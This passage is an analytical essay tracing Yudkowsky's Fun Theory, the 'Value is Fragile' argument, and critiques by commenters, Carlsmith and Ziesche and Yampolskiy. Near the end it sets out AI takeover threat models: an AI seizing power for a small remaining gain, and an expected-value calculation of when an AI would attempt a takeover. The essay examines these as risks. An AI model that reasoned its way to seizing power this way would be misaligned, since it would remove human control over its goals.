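*Growing Up is Hard* gives the main reason. Evolution tuned each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they were in our ancestors. One alteration may be harmless, but it uses up some of the brain's tolerance for change, so the second and third are more likely to cause damage. In *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky considers what the two words "change sex" would require of a mind and finds an enormously complex alteration with many hidden subproblems. He still thought that transhumans would need some new emotions, but he wanted them to come slowly and with superintelligent help. The 2002 essay's method of keeping people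 interested for a million years thus became one of the last things to try.

Abolishing pain would also require altering minds. In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky considers the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to replace suffering in all sentient life with gradients of bliss. Yudkowsky thinks this is very probably feasible. One objection draws on Orwell, who suspected that people can describe happiness only by contrast, as when Dickens shows a poor family enjoying a roast goose. If happiness itself depends on contrast, removing pain might turn the mildest discomfort into the new agony. Yudkowsky answers that pleasure and pain use different brain circuits, and that he has never heard of people born unable to feel pain finding too little pleasure intolerable. This is limited evidence, because those people can still be lonely or bereaved.

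He still leans towards the "path of courage", which would make people stronger and remove the pain that destroys them, but keep other pain. There might be broken legs and broken hearts, "but no broken people". He complains that our world is lopsided, since a novice can cause pain in seconds that outweighs the pleasure a skilled lover can give in hours. He also fears that deleting large parts of human nature might collapse it into something much simpler. But he admits that he may only be afraid of a bigger change, and he ends the post undecided.

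The 2002 essay kept some unhappiness so that other people could relieve it. The later posts also keep some, but for different reasons. On the path of courage, pain remains as a warning and as part of being recognisably human.

*Serious Stories* also reverses the essay's warning to novelists. Yudkowsky now takes seriously the argument that a world with no stories worth reading would not be worth living in, although he points out that the best story and the best life are different things. *31 Laws of Fun* tells authors how to attempt a story set in a "eutopia", his word for a world that is actually better to live in. They should learn to write somewhere easier first, and avoid falling back on a dark lord who is about to kill everybody. He adds that life will never be too easy for the characters as long as they can make things difficult for each other.

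In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky describes inventing a better world in which he would feel out of place, as Benjamin Franklin would in ours. His invented world has no science textbooks, and talking about science in public is as rude as giving away the end of a film, because both spoil the pleasure of discovery. He had expected to dislike the place but was drawn to it.

### Why he replaced the essay

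The notice on the essay's page gives no reason for calling it obsolete. Yudkowsky has disowned much of his early work, telling readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and calling 2002–2003 "an iffy call". Elsewhere he declared everything dated 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, which includes this essay from January 2002. But the same web page lists the essay among his current writings, not in its separate group of "older essays", so his general distrust of his early work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

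*Serious Stories* comes closest to a direct statement. Yudkowsky recalls that he once thought of an AI as a safe genie that would grant wishes to individuals. If people could wish every problem away, there would be nothing to write stories about. He later decided that even a safe genie was a bad idea, and that he should have taken the lack of stories as a warning. He does not mention the 2002 essay, where he reasoned differently and blamed readers' emotions. The recollection explains why he stopped believing the conclusion, but it may describe an earlier line of reasoning that led him there.

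His views about morality had also changed, which probably matters more. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) he described an argument that had once persuaded him to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. If moral truths existed, a superintelligence would probably discover them. If they didn't, a world in which his AI killed everyone would be no less valuable than this one, so he had nothing to lose either way. The argument wrongly assumes that nothing has value unless value is part of the universe itself. People can value their lives, and be right to, even if it isn't.

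*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) falls between those two positions. Yudkowsky imagines somebody who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this would hand over box B, which in one sense is what the person wants. Yudkowsky proposes that a Friendly AI should do something similar for humanity, by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. On this view, people can still be wrong about what is good, as they could be if morality were objective, but the standard for correcting them comes from human minds.

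By the time he wrote the fun posts, Yudkowsky had dropped the essay's proviso that an objective morality might make fun irrelevant. He wrote in the *Prolegomena* that no external authority says the future should not be fun, and he based the series on whether people would, on reflection, want the life he describes for themselves and others. This also largely resolves the essay's worry that an appetite for puzzles is arbitrary "when viewed at a sufficiently high level", since there is no higher level with better values.

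This change plausibly produced the longer list as well, though Yudkowsky never says so. In 1998 he had expected a superintelligence to work out what was worth wanting. If the answer lies in human minds instead, someone has to look at what humans care about, and a single formula about new problems leaves out most of it. A simpler explanation may be enough. He had written 26 posts on a subject he had once covered in a single page, and he preferred that people read the posts.

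## How Fun Theory entered the argument about AI and human values

On 29 January 2009, three days after *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that its main claim relied on more of his earlier posts than any other statement he could pick. The claim is that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are the standards people use when they revise their morals.)

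Yudkowsky thought a good future would look like a galactic civilisation of strange beings, with pleasures he could not begin to understand. But anyone who finds such a civilisation appealing is probably assuming that its members are conscious, that they enjoy themselves without repeating one experience forever, and that they spend their time "learning, discovering, freely choosing". He referred readers to his Fun Theory posts for the details those short words leave out.

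Yudkowsky argued in "Singularity Fun Theory" (2002) that there is enough novelty to satisfy a mind that wants it, but he later argued that most possible minds would not want it.

### Three minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky first imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Peer's table legs affected only Peer, but this mind would fill a large part of the universe with its one repeated experience.

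Another mind knows exactly which feelings humans enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, or helped a friend, when it has done neither. A mind might also have every human value except concern for conscious experience, and so make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this last mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

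The Fun Theory posts had already defended these values. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. In *High Challenge*, he had explained why a runner should want real rivals.

Yudkowsky makes two claims here that are easy to confuse. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines complexity as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program specifying them would be long. Fragility is the thesis that losing even a small part of those values could produce a future most people would find unacceptable. The page compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

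But a phone number is simple, since ten digits hold only about 33 bits. A photograph of your friend may take millions of bits to specify, yet you could change a few hundred pixels and still recognise the face. So something can be fragile or complex without being both. LessWrong describes Fun Theory as "Part of the complexity of value thesis", which seems accurate. A long account of what makes life worth living is evidence that human values are complex, but showing that they are fragile takes a separate argument.

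That argument, made through the three imagined minds, works only if some values multiply instead of adding up. If a good future were the sum of ten equal parts, losing one would leave 90% of the value, but if the parts multiplied, losing one would leave nothing. The claim that values multiply is most convincing for consciousness, because it is hard to say who benefits from a universe that nobody experiences. It is less convincing for boredom, since many people would think one wonderful experience, endlessly repeated, was much better than nothing.

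### The inference to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky argues that valuable things come into existence because something that values them acts to produce them. His usual contrast is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that always chooses the action that leads to the most paperclips. It might understand human values, but it would have no reason to adopt them, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips. If such an AI controlled the future, human values would not reappear, since there would be "nothing left to want to bring it back".

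In 1998 Yudkowsky thought that a mind would get rid of its mistakes by permanently losing goals, but by 2009 he thought that losing goals this way could leave the future without anything good.

Yudkowsky concludes that a Friendly AI must inherit human values in detail. Programmers would not have to write them all down. Under his Coherent Extrapolated Volition proposal, the AI would work them out from human minds. The argument depends on the AI being so powerful that nobody can correct it afterwards. If people could still change its goals, they would probably notice a mistake such as showing everyone the same film every night fairly soon, and could fix it.

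Yudkowsky expected objections from people who consider it parochial to impose human values on the future, a view he had once held. He replied that wanting a strange and diverse future is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser does not share. He presented the argument to AI researchers in a 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, where he again recommended that AI inherit human values in detail.

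### Would any intelligent agent get bored?

The example of the mind without boredom assumes that an AI could be highly intelligent and never get bored. Yudkowsky defends this in *In Praise of Boredom* by distinguishing terminal values, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental values, which they want as a means to something else. Evolution probably gave us boredom because it made our ancestors explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. An agent without this desire would explore only when doing so helped it achieve its other goals.

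Suppose an agent has 1,000 options, each with a fixed payoff, and 1,000,000 rounds. It tries every option once and then repeats the best one for the remaining 999,000 rounds, or 99.9% of its time. A person would soon get bored of that option, but the agent has nothing left to learn and no reason to stop. Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximiser to behave in much the same way. It would research heavily at first, do less as the research yielded less, and spend the rest of its time making paperclips by the best method it had found.

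One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* argued that boredom is "a universal instrumental value". An agent that keeps searching the same place will miss whatever is elsewhere, so any agent with ambitious goals needs some tendency to move on. On this view, Yudkowsky's optimiser is a special case that repeats itself only because it has exhausted its possibilities.

This objection is stronger if the world keeps changing. Suppose the payoffs in the example are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all of them change every 2,000 rounds. Each change makes what the agent has learned useless, but trying all 1,000 options again would take half of each period. If the agent has to decide in advance how many to try, it does best by trying about 62 and repeating the best one for the other 1,938 rounds. Exploration rises from 0.1% of its time to about 3%, but the other 97% is still repetition.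 If the payoffs changed every ten rounds, it would try four options and repeat the best one for the other six rounds.

A changing world makes the agent explore more, and a rapidly changing one makes it explore a lot. But it would stop as soon as the changes did, whereas a person would still want something new. Readers discussed this again in the comments on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the LessWrong announcement of the 2011 paper. One asked whether calling this boredom was like saying that an efficient optimiser experiences hunger whenever it needs to eat.

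Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, judged positions with a function of about 8,000 parts. A commenter on *Value is Fragile* argued that nobody needs to preserve those parts, because anyone who knows that the aim is to win at chess can work out new ones. He thought human values were the same sort of implementation detail. The reply was that a Deep Blue that enjoyed the 8,000 parts for their own sake would have every reason to preserve them, whatever its programmers had wanted. This seems right to the extent that people value novelty for itself.

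Yudkowsky's claim is harder to defend if AIs compete. One commenter argued that it applies fully only if a single AI takes over quickly and then has no rivals. The commenter noted that parrots, dogs and humans suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins apparently do not, and suggested that animals get bored if they have to learn during their lives. By this reasoning, if AIs kept competing in a changing environment, only those that learned would stay powerful, and they would need something like boredom. The evidence is rather weak, because the commenter identified the animals that don't mind boredom mostly by how little they move, and all animals share a common ancestor.

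Yudkowsky accepted part of this. In the comments he rated the probability of human-like boredom as "medium" for an evolved alien species and "low" for a paperclip maximiser. His reply therefore holds best for an AI that faces no serious competition. It is less secure for an AI that does, because humans came to have boredom through competition. But competition does not always reward curiosity, and very simple programs often win tournaments between programs.

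Other readers thought that a paperclip maximiser's career would be interesting whether or not it got bored. It might have to solve endless mathematical problems, including some of the kind that Yudkowsky had relied on in *Complex Novelty*, though it would work only on those that helped it make paperclips. When a commenter predicted that its history would fill more interesting books than humans have ever written, Yudkowsky doubted that anybody would be there to see it and was sure that nobody would be there to appreciate it. His reply shifts the dispute from boredom to consciousness. This makes his case stronger, although he knows less about consciousness than about boredom.

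### Do human preferences contain enough information?

Roko, a commenter on the index to the series, raised a different problem. If things are good only relative to somebody's preferences, then human preferences have to determine what the distant future should be like. But a human brain can store only a finite amount of information, and the preferences that all humans share contain even less. Roko thought that satisfying those shared preferences would produce a "low grade utopia" resembling Banks's Culture, and that people who wanted to go further would have to acquire new preferences more or less at random.

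He tried to measure the problem by writing down an ambitious wish, which included understanding all of science and finding the most compatible partner in the world. The wish was about 330 characters long, or 330 bits at one bit per character. Another commenter objected that it relies on much information already built into English and human concepts.

Vladimir Nesov, also a commenter, replied by comparing human preferences to a formula for pi. The formula fits on a small piece of paper and determines the ten-thousandth digit exactly, even though the paper cannot calculate it. Human preferences might likewise determine the answers to questions that no human can yet think about. Roko answered that the hundredth digit makes almost no difference to the value of pi, so perhaps the later details of the future would hardly matter either. Nesov suggested imagining that the digits arrive one at a time,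 so that each is as important when it arrives as the early ones are now.

Nesov's analogy answers the simplest version of the objection by showing that a finite description can determine infinitely many details. It is also consistent with the complexity of value, since a finite description can still be far too long to reduce to a few simple rules. But it does not show that human preferences work like a formula. Pi has only one correct ten-thousandth digit, while two reasonable ways of working out what a person would want after a million years might give different answers.

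Roko suspected that boredom would make this worse. A bored immortal might see a flock of birds, wonder what it is like to be a swarm, and become one, so that a chance event changed everything he wanted afterwards. Roko made an exception for scientists, because they try to discover truths that do not depend on the route they take. However, chance is not obviously so bad. Many of people's deepest attachments already depend on whom they happened to meet, and people do not usually value their friends less because they met by chance.

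### How far fragility extends

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a general argument that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. The best he found was a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree about every familiar situation, but a very powerful optimiser would search far beyond those situations for whatever scored highest on its own values. In unfamiliar situations, the judgments of the two sets might be unrelated.

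Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, because somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also mentions the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's three minds differ from humans in very specific ways. Each lacks a whole value, which is a much bigger mistake than getting a value slightly wrong.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with pleasant experiences that have no connection to reality. If losing boredom makes the future worthless, then from Yudkowsky's point of view these people are little better than paperclip maximisers. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* raised a milder version of this problem in 2009. Some people, he wrote, can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times, while others need each new *Final Fantasy*. He asked whether it would be fair to give each group half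 the energy if the second group's fun used far more of it.

Carlsmith considers the reply that all humans would agree if they thought for long enough, and calls it a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without it, a strict believer in fragility might trust nobody else with the future, or even only their present self, since reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't go that far, and thinks many humans would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, small differences in values are not always fatal, and some AIs with slightly wrong values might also do tolerably well.

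In a later essay, Yudkowsky separated how an AI would use power from whether it would seize power at all. The fragility of value bears directly on how an AI would use power, but it is not needed to explain why an AI would seize power if doing so were very easy. In that case, an AI that already got 99% of what it wanted from a world run by humans might still take over for the last 1%.

Fragility applies to an AI's values as well as to human values, which also matters if a takeover would be risky. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the AI values success at 100 and failure at 0, so that the attempt is worth 50 to it on average. The AI would not attempt a takeover if it valued a human-run future at 99, but it would if it valued that future at 1. Both sides therefore have more reason to fight when each sees less value in the other's ideal future.

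Carlsmith also warns that the paperclip example makes repetition look like the central problem. An AI that spent eternity calculating the digits of pi or generating random static would never get stuck in a loop, but its future would be as empty as one full of paperclips. So boredom alone would not prevent an empty future, even if every intelligent agent had it.

### A formal version of Fun Space

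Ziesche and Yampolskiy returned in 2016 to the older problem of how much fun there is. They defined a true-or-false function, fun(mind, information). It is true if the mind can turn the information into knowledge and either has never done so before ("novelty fun") or enjoys the process regardless ("process fun"). A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Euler had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid had already proved. Washing the dishes normally provides neither kind of fun.

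They then imagine a table with a row for every possible mind and a column for every possible piece of information. Fun Space as a whole is infinite if the table contains "true" infinitely many times, and a particular human has an infinite Fun Space if that person's row does. They write "This we cannot prove" of the claim that Fun Space as a whole is infinite, and they have no formal answer to whether a particular human's is, so an infinite supply of fun was still an assumption fourteen years after Yudkowsky's essay. They think it almost certain that some humans lack access to an infinite Fun Space, though they expect future generations to be able to reach more of it.

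Their definition also leaves out the condition that made the problem difficult for Yudkowsky. An activity counts as process fun no matter how often the mind has done it before, so every table leg Peer makes would count. They also consider a mind that finds everything fun. If such a mind is possible, its row alone contains "true" infinitely many times, which makes Fun Space infinite for a reason Yudkowsky would have rejected.

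They credit Yudkowsky with the term "fun space" and cite the 2009 sequence. They also attribute to the sequence the statement that "Novelty appears to be one of the major keys to fun", and that infinite fun requires infinite novelty. The wording comes verbatim from the 2002 essay, which is not among their references. They end the quotation just before Yudkowsky's condition that the mind be "philosophically acceptable".
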